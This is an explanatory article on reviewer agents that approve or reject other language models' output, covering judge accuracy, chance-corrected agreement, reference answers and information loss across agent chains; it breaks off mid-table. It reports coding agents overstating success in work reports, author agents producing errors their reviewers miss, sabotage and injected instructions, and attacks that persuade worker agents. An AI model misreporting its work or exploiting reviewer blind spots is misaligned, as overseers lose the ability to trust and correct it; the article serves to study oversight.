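# Reviewer agents as a safeguard in AI pipelines, and what their approval is worth

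## What a reviewer agent does and what its approval claims

A reviewer agent is a large language model that reads the output of another language model and approves it, rejects it or comments on it. In this field, an "agent" is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and usually has tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code. The model under review is called the author agent. Developers add reviewer agents to automated pipelines, where one model's output feeds the next step and no person reads everything in between. Reviewer agents now check mathematical proofs, program code, research reports and commands that another agent is about to run. Developers hope the reviewer will catch the author agent's mistakes. Whether it can depends a good deal on what it is given to read, which is often less than its verdict suggests.

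### From task to verdict

Suppose a manager asks an AI system for the company's third-quarter sales. The author agent opens a spreadsheet that lists them as $2.4 million, but writes, "Third-quarter sales were $4.2 million, up 5 percent from $4.0 million in the second quarter." A program then prompts the reviewer agent with the manager's request, the author's sentence and an instruction to check the work. The prompt does not include the spreadsheet, and the reviewer has no tool for opening it. The reviewer answers "approve", so a few lines of ordinary code, called the gate, forward the sentence to the manager. If the reviewer had answered "reject", the gate would have returned the sentence to the author agent with the reviewer's comments.

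The case is invented, but its design is typical. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tested nearly the simplest version of this design. An author model solves an olympiad mathematics problem. The reviewer receives the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and returns ACCEPT or REJECT with a written critique. After a rejection, the author model revises its solution once, with no second review.

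The wording of the reviewer's prompt matters too. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, prints one such prompt in full. The reviewer gets the task and the other agents' outputs, must check every step for accuracy, completeness and logical consistency, and must end with one of two verdicts. It is told to approve "if all steps and the final answer are correct". This is reasonable for a mathematics problem, since the reviewer can redo the steps. In the sales pipeline, the reviewer would have no means of making that judgement, and neither verdict would let it say so.

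Gates differ in how binding the reviewer's verdict is. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) use the word "verification" only when the verdict binds the system and comes from a component other than the one that produced the work. They also want a limit on the number of rejections, after which the system declines to answer instead of returning its last attempt. Many pipelines are less strict. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a screening step called Jev first chooses between "pass" and "escalate", and only escalated work reaches the language-model reviewer, so "passed" at that checkpoint can mean that the reviewer never read the work.

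### Where reviewers sit

In research pipelines, the reviewer acts as a critic. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which several reviewer agents examine each mathematical report, using tools to check references and code. The report becomes final only when all of them approve. If the author agent cannot win their approval, the system warns the user that the report may contain unresolved problems. One rejection helped settle an open question in group theory, when the mathematician M. Lackenby read a proof that a reviewer had marked as flawed and saw how to fill the gap. The developers also report that an author agent that cannot repair an argument, but must still satisfy the reviewers, sometimes ends up with one that is still wrong but whose errors the reviewers no longer detect. They call this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and consider it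 relatively rare.

In coding teams, the reviewer handles quality assurance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a system that builds applications with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Its engineers first had to turn questions such as whether a design is good into criteria a model could grade against. Commercial coding products now include similar reviewers.

A reviewer can also check an action before it is taken. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) puts a committee of two GPT-5 models between an agent and LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. When the agent tries to submit a job, each committee member reads the whole history of the subtask, including tool calls and their results, and votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious.

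In evaluations, the reviewer scores work, and its verdict goes into a results table instead of deciding whether the work proceeds. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of language models as long-term personal assistants, had two reviewer models read records of what each assistant did. The records omitted the assistant's identity, its earlier scores and the labels that gave the final outcome, but they included the text the assistant had written, which could describe its own results.

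### Where the practice came from

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM-as-a-judge, its term for using a language model to score or compare outputs. The judges compared two answers, graded a single answer, or graded an answer with the help of a reference answer known to be correct. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. That result did much to gain acceptance for the method, but it measures agreement on which answer people preferred, and people don't always prefer the correct one.

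*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) later expressed the operation as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate outputs and R is the result, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. A reviewer agent in a pipeline judges a single candidate (n = 1), and R is either approve or reject. The agent has no other answer to compare with the candidate, and any source or reference must be supplied in the prompt.

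The idea of a reviewer agent also comes from role-based coding frameworks. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) modelled a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer, each a language model with its own instructions. Each role works from the previous role's documents. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) points out a drawback of this design: an engineer who starts from the architect's plan may never find out which bugs the files contain. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) includes a MetaGPT-style reviewer prompt that ends in LGTM or LBTM, programmers' shorthand for "looks good to me" and "looks bad to me". Hong and colleagues found that their first versions missed errors in review, so they added a step in which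 the engineer writes tests, runs them and debugs the code, with up to three retries.

By December 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* offered developers a recipe for the loop, in which one model call generates output and another evaluates it. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists the loop among the three patterns the company sees most often in production.

### What an approval can mean

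A reviewer agent's approval can mean that the output is well formed, that it is consistent with the material in the reviewer's prompt, or that it is true. People further down the pipeline tend to assume it means the output is true, but often the reviewer has established only one of the first two.

The sales sentence is well formed. It names a quarter, gives an amount in dollars and answers the question. Ordinary code could check all of that, and some reviewers do little more. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds and three groups, one of which is task verification. That group makes up 23.5 percent of the failures in the paper's data, according to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Buteau, summarising Cemri et al., writes that verifiers often checked whether code compiled or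 whether placeholder comments remained, and that one chess program passed such checks but was unusable. Afoud and Wu remark that a check written as program code passes any error its rule does not describe.

The sentence is also consistent. An increase from 4.0 to 4.2 is 5 percent, and nothing in the sentence conflicts with the manager's request. Consistency checks are useful. The reviewer agent in *Anchor* (2026), which audits tasks for a benchmark, reads seven files per task and looks for inconsistencies between them, such as an instruction that states a constraint the scoring program never tests. It also runs the tests and attaches the results, so it does more than read. But consistency is a relation between pieces of text, so an author agent that starts from a wrong number and calculates correctly will still produce a consistent report.

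Only a claim of truth needs independent verification, which means checking the output against something the author agent did not supply or control, such as a source, a test or a calculation. For the sales figure, the reviewer would have to open the spreadsheet. If the author agent pasted the relevant rows under its sentence, that would not be enough, because the reviewer would be comparing two things the author wrote.

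Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, give a small example from a platform they run. An agent there had announced ten code fixes as verified. When they searched for each fix in the file the agent had named, four failed the check. That count makes the failures sound worse than they were, since the code was in another file in two cases and in another directory in one. They could not reproduce the fourth. Ten claims from one platform can't be used to estimate rates elsewhere. Still, anyone who relied on the announcements to find the fixes would have been misled several times, and could not have told from the announcements which ones were wrong.

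### How the figure can go wrong upstream

The author agent may report $2.4 million as $4.2 million for several reasons. It may swap two digits or read the wrong row, which is ordinary error. Someone may have altered the spreadsheet, so that the agent accurately copies a false figure. The agent may follow a hostile instruction, contained in a document it read, to report a higher number. Or it may misreport the figure to pursue some goal of its own, which is deliberate sabotage. An agent is compromised if its output is wrong for any reason other than ordinary error.

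Reviewers would have plenty to catch even if agents made only ordinary errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports in which coding agents told developers what they had done, and found that 37.24 percent contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user found out only after restarting the server and getting the same errors. Among the claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong, the most common problem was overstated success (69.3 percent).

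Such failures are usually silent. In the tests of *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating multi-agent systems, the system returned a wrong or incomplete answer without an error message in about 75 percent of failures. Attacks and ordinary errors also produce similar symptoms. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework, links invented content, injected instructions and poisoned memory to overlapping sets of visible symptoms, including drift from the assigned task, which appears under all three.

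So the reviewer may see the same fluent sentence whichever of the four kinds of failure produced it. A language model writes just as smoothly when it has misread a row, and the evidence of what went wrong stays in the author agent's files and working history. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, note that summaries and handovers can also remove provenance, the record of where a claim came from, even when each message is valid by itself. The committee that guards the atomic simulations can at least attempt a vote of Malicious, because its members can compare what the tools returned with what the agent then wrote. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) re-runs the grading of an agent's work to check its claim of success, but notes that even this full check proves a report false without proving that the agent knew it was.

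The cause still matters because it determines which remedy works. A reviewer that opened the spreadsheet would catch the swapped digits. It would probably also catch the hostile instruction and the sabotage, as long as the spreadsheet was sound. It would miss the altered spreadsheet, and would approve the report with better grounds than before. An agent bent on sabotage, unlike one that swaps digits by accident, can choose the wording most likely to satisfy its reviewer. A model that reads only a corrupted report may inherit the error, as all five models in that position did in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026).

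### False approval and false rejection

A reviewer that must approve or reject can be wrong in two ways. The false approval rate is the share of bad outputs that it approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. In Tanveer's experiment, the author model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of 100 problems correctly, and the reviewer was gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family. We can calculate from the published rates how many correct and incorrect solutions the reviewer approved and rejected.

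| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right (52) | 51, correct approvals | 1, false rejection |
| Answer is wrong (48) | 21, false approvals | 27, correct rejections |

The false approval rate is 21/48, or 44 percent, and the false rejection rate is 1/52, or 2 percent. Neither rate means much without the other. When the author model reviewed its own answers, it approved only 7 of the 48 wrong ones but rejected 18 of the 52 right ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, rejected none of the right answers but approved 46 of the 48 wrong ones. The share of approved answers that are wrong is a separate measure, because it also depends on how often the author model errs.

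The study used small models and a single set of problems, and Tanveer calls it a pilot. The set-up probably made gpt-oss-20b look more lenient than it was. The model saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions, and the program counted 16 percent of the model's reviews as approvals because it could not read their format. Some of the 21 false approvals may therefore be reviews with no usable verdict.

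Whether an approval is false also depends on what it claims. If the reviewer of the sales sentence vouched only for consistency, its approval was correct, but if the manager takes the approval to mean that the company sold $4.2 million, it is false. Tanveer could fill in the table because every problem had a known numerical answer that a program could check against. A business that runs the sales pipeline sees only how many reports the reviewer approved and how many it rejected, so someone has to open the spreadsheet to find out how many of each were right.

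## Judging an answer without a reference answer

Most reviewer agents have no reference answer, because a business that already had the answers would have little reason to pay for an author agent. They have only the request, the output and whatever the model learned in training. That is enough for some kinds of work, but for others the reviewer has little basis for judgment except how convincing the answer looks.

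### When checking is easier than solving

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication. Similarly, someone has to think of a proof step, but a reader only has to check whether it follows from the lines above. Code that comes with tests is even easier to check, because a computer can run the tests and the result doesn't depend on anyone's reading. However, the result covers only the cases that the tests try.

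A reviewer can redo a calculation, but it can't work out a fact such as a date. Suppose an author agent writes that a small museum opened in 1931. If the true year were 1934, nothing else in the sentence would look wrong. A reviewer that knew the date from its training could check it, but could also have answered the question itself. The sales report contains both kinds of claim, since the reviewer can recalculate the percentage but not the sales figure.

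Many tasks require both calculation and knowledge that a reviewer may not have. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease, with payments totaling $21,000, affects a set of accounts after nine months. The arithmetic is easy to check, because $21,000 over two years is $10,500 a year, and nine months of that is $7,875. But spreading the payments evenly is right only because an accounting standard allows a simplified treatment for leases on low-value items. A reviewer that doesn't know this rule could confirm all the arithmetic in an answer without noticing that the answer applied the wrong rule.

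Checking an answer isn't always easier for a language model than producing one, even when the facts are in the prompt. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers, with the passage as the only source of information. On three of four benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the weight a model's internal calculations give to each part of its prompt. When judging, the models gave the passage three to five times less attention than when answering, and they gave very little to the answer they were judging. Two models grading their own work are a narrow sample, and attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the result counts against the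 assumption that a model able to do a task can also check it.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) points out that developers often pick a judge model because it ranks high for its own answers, assuming that it will also judge well. Earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether models that answer well also judge well.

### Falling back on plausibility

A language model that must return a verdict will return one even if it can't establish the facts. It can still judge by clues, such as whether the answer is fluent, has the expected form and length, and resembles correct answers in the model's training data. Many wrong answers do look wrong, so these clues have some value, but they are weak evidence because author agents write just as smoothly when they are wrong.

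Without a reference answer, judges tend to err by approving wrong answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found this tendency when it tested judges in three languages, with and without a reference answer in the prompt. Adding the reference answer reversed up to 85 percent of the verdicts in the most extreme case, and a comparison with human annotations on part of the data showed that the changes were generally in the right direction.

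Numerical ratings are also generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models, including three trained specifically for judging, on responses to 5,000 prompts. Each judge rated one response at a time without a reference. The ratings crowded near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses seeming strong when read alone. They also varied from run to run. If a pipeline approves work above a fixed score and nearly everything scores 8 or 9 out of 10, a threshold of 7 stops almost nothing, and a threshold of 9 may separate outputs mostly by random variation between runs. Showing the judge two responses side by side can help, but a reviewer agent usually has only one.

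The pattern also appears in work a reviewer could in principle reason through. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged whether the feedback was valid. Most approved nearly all the valid feedback, but also much of the invalid feedback. A model's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head contests between models, didn't predict how well it recognised bad feedback.

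### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Studies of judges usually report agreement, the share of verdicts that match those of a human expert. A very lenient judge can score high on this measure. If 90 of 100 outputs are good, a reviewer that approves everything without reading it agrees with the expert 90 percent of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, pₑ, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

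κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the reviewer that approves everything, the observed agreement (pₒ) and the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

In the olympiad results, the reviewer gpt-oss-20b made the correct decision on 78 of the 100 solutions, so pₒ is 0.78. If it had distributed its 72 approvals at random among the 52 right and 48 wrong solutions, it would have approved a right solution in about 37 percent of cases (0.72 × 0.52) and rejected a wrong one in about 13 percent (0.28 × 0.48). That makes pₑ about 0.51, and kappa is (0.78 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.55. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98 of the 100 solutions and made the correct decision on 54, which gives it a kappa of 0.04.

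*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 judge models from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where human raters chose the better of two answers or called a tie, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the raters 84.9 percent of the time, yet its kappa was 0.51, and no other judge's was higher.

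Chance alone can't account for a gap that large. Norman and his co-authors put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three possible verdicts. At that level, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Ties probably explain much of the difference, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human raters called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. The numbers fit the formula much better on RewardBench, where one response in each pair is always the better one. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels there 94 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.88 if chance agreement is one half, almost exactly the reported value. The average gap on RewardBench was only about 10 points. The gaps of 34 to 41 points therefore depend a good deal on MT-Bench and how the study scored it, and nobody should subtract them from agreement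 figures elsewhere.

The differences between benchmarks matter more for reviewer agents. All 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, a test of preference. The same judges scored between 0.27 and 0.88 on JudgeBench, which has 350 items labelled for correctness. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a developer who chose it for its MT-Bench result would have one of the study's weakest judges of correctness.

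### Questions the judge cannot answer

A low kappa doesn't show why a judge fails. Krumdick and colleagues tested one explanation by checking whether each judge could answer the questions it was grading.

The researchers combined their finance questions with 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, giving 1,200 responses. Using a reference answer, three expert annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or unclear, and counted a response with any wrong part as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14 percent of responses without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers already had each judge's answer to every question and knew whether the annotators had accepted it.

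The table gives each judge's kappa with the experts when it graded one response at a time, as a reviewer agent does.

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Human-written reference, judge had answered correctly | Human-written reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
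| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, agreement on questions that the judge had answered wrongly was close to chance. The same judges graded those questions far better once they had a reference, so the problem was mostly that they lacked the answer, not that the questions were harder to grade. The margins of error are wide (0.14 either way for GPT-4o's 0.16), and the difference for Yi is small because it judged everything poorly. Knowing the answer didn't guarantee good judgement, since GPT-4o reached only 0.46 even on questions it had answered correctly.

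One remedy is to have the judge write its own answer first and grade against that. When judges had to pick the correct one of two responses, this raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't, because it was comparing both responses with a wrong answer. When judges graded single responses, the effect was mixed, and Llama and Qwen improved slightly even on questions they had got wrong.

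These judges are now old models. Newer models will answer more of the questions correctly, but the author agent will often be a newer model too, and the wrong answers that reach the reviewer will come disproportionately from questions that are hard for models in general.

### Position bias and repeatability

Developers sometimes test a judge by running it several times on the same material. Matching verdicts give them reason to think the judge is stable, but not that it is right.

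Norman and colleagues repeated comparisons unchanged to measure repeatability, and separately swapped the order of the two answers to measure position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but swapping the order changed its verdict in 19 percent of MT-Bench comparisons and 37 percent of JudgeBench comparisons. The study calculates position bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Qwen's score was 0.192, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.002. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as Pro, had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

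This high repeatability is partly due to the settings. The researchers ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The study of single ratings drew ten samples for each response and found much less stable scores.

The order of the answers mattered more on the harder benchmark. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9 percent on MT-Bench to 17 percent on JudgeBench, and for GPT-4o-mini it rose from 13 to 38 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest judges of correctness, it fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percent. The overall rise is probably because irrelevant features like order sway a model more when it can't tell from the content which answer is better. *BabelJudge* (2026) found something similar across languages. When the order of Swahili answers changed, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same verdict only 48 percent of the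 time, which the paper likens to flipping a coin.

Better judges are less biased by the order of the answers, but they still have some bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), swapping the answers changed 32 percent of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7 percent of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

A reviewer agent that reads only one output can't favor it for its position, but being repeatable still doesn't make the reviewer accurate. A reviewer that approves the $4.2 million on every run is perfectly repeatable, whether or not the figure is correct. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating grading criteria automatically, reports that GPT-5 mini reached the same judgement on 97.2 percent of criteria over eight runs. The paper also compares the model's judgements with those of human experts on more than 3,400 pairs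 of response and criterion, which measures agreement with experts in a way that repeated runs cannot.

### What a reference answer changes

A grader with a reference answer can compare two texts instead of checking a claim about the world. The grader still has to decide what counts as a match. Under the instructions that *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave its human annotators, if the reference is "December 20", then "December" is too vague and counts as wrong, but "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the extra detail isn't false. A grader can make most of these decisions without knowing when the event took place. This helps explain why *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

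A reference answer has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4 references supplied with the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa across the judges was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a reference that the researchers had deliberately made slightly wrong. A developer can therefore let a model draft the references if a person checks them.

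A different problem is that judges can reject correct answers when the references are incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges had to say whether each of 624 answers matched the references. Only 5 of their mistakes were too lenient and 66 were too strict, mostly because the references left out an acceptable answer. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch often meant only that the references didn't cover it. For 26 answers that human annotators considered factually correct but the reference-based labels counted as wrong, judges with only the references gave mean scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that received retrieved facts instead gave 0.65 to 0.78.

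If a task has many good answers, a single reference may not help. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges a correct reference summary of a news article and asked them to find errors in another summary. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Judges with the reference summary scored 0.552, and judges with only the summary they were checking scored 0.565. Two accurate summaries of an article can pick different facts, so a fact missing from the reference may still be true. The reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

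Law exams lie in between, since a good essay can follow the reference solution in substance but differ from it in wording. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has its judges grade three control answers for each case along with the essays: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives high marks to the solution to the wrong case must be rewarding legal style. Any developer with a few reference answers can run the same test on a reviewer before relying on it.

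### When the reference contradicts the model's own answer

A correct and complete reference helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do so by changing the references. A judge's "belief" here means the answer it gives when asked the question directly.

Each question had an original reference and a swapped one that named someone or something else. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon, and the swapped one was either a plausible alternative, Jens Lehmann, or a random person from the same dataset, Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The researchers wrote one candidate answer to match each reference. A judge that followed its instructions would approve an answer if it matched the reference the judge had been given and reject it otherwise, regardless of whether the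 answer was true. The researchers tested 13 judges on four sets of questions, and human annotators checked the material.

The judges were nearly always right with the original references, but many did badly when the references were randomly swapped. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o fell from 98.5 percent accuracy to 49.8 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.0 percent to 36.2 percent. Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50 percent. Llama's lower score means it also approved answers that contradicted the reference it was given. Accuracy fell most when both the reference and the answer were swapped, so judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the reference.

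Lee and his co-authors trace this to the judge's beliefs. In a further test, they took cases where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the procedure as long as it didn't conflict with what they would have answered. Accuracy also fell less when the swapped-in answer was plausible than when it was random, and more when it was a famous person than an obscure one.

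The paper's results give some reason to doubt its claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers fell from 99.0 to 85.2 percent on SciQ, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6 to 49.3. Larger models within a family weren't consistently better, and prompting judges to reason step by step didn't fix the problem. Training models to reason may work where such prompts don't, although GPT-5 and one pair of Qwen models are thin evidence for that.

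A judge is sometimes right to depart from the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges overruled an incorrect reference and graded the response correctly. But overruling is harmful when the facts have changed since the judge was trained. For example, if a company has a new head, the judge may reject both the correct answer and the correct reference because its training data names the old one. A bare "reject" doesn't show whether the reference was wrong or the judge was out of date, so a pipeline that supplies references should ask the judge to report separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong.

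### Where judges agree with experts

Judges agree well with experts on some tasks. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, compared a model's grading of GPT-4o's answers with that of human raters, who had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The two agreed in 88.3 percent of cases, and the published counts give a kappa of 0.74. The judge erred toward rejection, which is preferable in a reviewer meant to stop errors. It approved only about 3 percent of the answers that the humans considered wrong but rejected 15 percent of those they considered right, often because an answer was accurate but not specific enough.

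How well models' judgements match people's varies a great deal with the task. Bavaresco (2025) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of more than 70,000 items with human judgements, and found that models aligned well with people on tasks such as judging whether a response follows instructions. For that task, the instruction in the prompt is the standard. On other tasks agreement was inconsistent, even within a single task. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably improve it.

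Human experts don't always agree, so a model judge can hardly be expected to match them all. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three model judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it left out the decisive section of the law. The models also identified the omission but rated the reasoning acceptable. Yang and colleagues compared judges with human agreement on two datasets. On PandaLM, a general set of comparisons, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.75, against 0.92 for the human annotators. On a set of graded technical answers, the best judge scored 0.62 and the humans only 0.56, so human agreement was not a firm standard for the judge to meet.

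Newer models have narrowed the gap on questions of correctness. Norman and colleagues found that kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. On MT-Bench, the three OpenAI models were almost level at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46, so the older benchmark did not show the improvement. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may understate what the models can do with full reasoning.

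JudgeBench covers mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, much of which a capable model can work through without a reference answer. Reviewer agents in research pipelines face longer outputs, which developers often have them check against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for this task built partly from existing tests of research agents. Its developers warn against using it as a safety certification or as the only basis for decisions in deployed systems. Even with a rubric, a reviewer without access to the spreadsheet lacks the information to check an item such as "States third-quarter sales correctly", however capable the model is.

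## Reviewing a report without seeing its sources

In the sales pipeline, the author agent had opened the spreadsheet itself. Longer pipelines put several agents between the source and the reviewer, and each usually passes on a shorter account of what it received. The reviewer may be reading a summary of a summary, and even a very capable model can't notice a warning sign that an earlier agent left out.

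### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a spreadsheet has two tabs, one with the final accounts, showing third-quarter sales of $2.4 million, and one with an old draft headed "superseded", showing $4.2 million. An agent running on a small, cheap model opens the wrong tab and reports sales of $4.2 million. A second agent calculates the growth rate from that figure, a third writes a paragraph about a good quarter, and a reviewer agent reads the paragraph. The heading was visible to anyone who opened the draft, but the first agent didn't mention it, so no later agent has a reason to check which tab the number came from.

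Developers accept this loss because summaries let a system cover far more material than one model could read. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends several sub-agents to search in parallel. Each sub-agent summarizes its findings, and the lead agent writes the answer from these summaries. On Anthropic's internal test, the team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, also delegates side tasks to sub-agents. A sub-agent reads the files in its own context window (the text a model can draw on at one time) and, according to Anthropic's documentation, "returns only the summary".

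Errors that enter this way can be hard to trace. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents that keep reusing one another's messages can turn a small inaccuracy into a false consensus. By then, several agents have repeated the claim, though all may have taken it from the same source.

### A chain of three agents

Keegan Wang and Anantika Mannby measured how well a model does when it has only another agent's report. Their workshop paper, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, uses short passages from invented stories. Each passage comes with a two-answer question, such as which of two characters designed a treaty. Because the stories are invented, no model could have learned the answers in training.

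In one experiment, an attacking agent tried to talk a worker agent out of the correct answer. The worker then reported its conclusion to a third agent, the aggregator, which gave the final answer without seeing the source passage or the attack. An aggregator normally combines reports from several agents, but this one had only one report, so it was in the same position as a reviewer agent that reads only the author agent's output.

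The researchers tested five aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. With an honest worker, the aggregators were wrong in 0 of 780 trials. With a compromised worker, each was wrong in 94.7 to 98.0 percent of trials, and most of the exceptions were cases where the attack on the worker had failed. When the worker had accepted the false answer, the aggregator repeated it in 751 of 757 trials. When the researchers also gave the aggregators the original passage, errors fell back to 0 in 780 trials, even though the workers reported false answers as often as before.

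These figures don't mean that the aggregators had poor judgement. A model that has only one report about an invented story has no reason to prefer the answer the report rejects. A stronger model would have no more information, which is probably why all five performed so similarly. The best response would be that the claim can't be verified, but a question with two options doesn't allow that answer, and neither does a choice between "approve" and "reject".

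A related test of 13 models also separated judgement from access to the source. Each model first answered correctly from a passage, and then another agent argued for a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned 179 of 180 correct answers when the researchers had removed the passage, but none when the passage stayed in the prompt. Eleven other models also never abandoned a correct answer while they had the passage. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, did so on half of the questions.

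### Strong models that delegate their reading

Wang and Mannby also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to answer the same kind of question from a store of files in which the researchers had planted false records. The genuine record stayed in the store, so the correct answer was always available. The false records carried two warning signs about their origin, which a reader could spot by comparing them with the genuine record.

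In some trials, a strong model searched the files itself, and in others it had to send a weaker sub-agent and answer from the sub-agent's report. In Claude Code, the strong model was Opus 5 and the weaker one was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the number of questions, out of 180, on which the false records led to a wrong answer. Sets A and B are different sets of false records.

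| Product and records | Strong model reads the files | Weaker model reads and answers alone | Strong model relies on weaker sub-agent | Strong model relies on equally strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, set A | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
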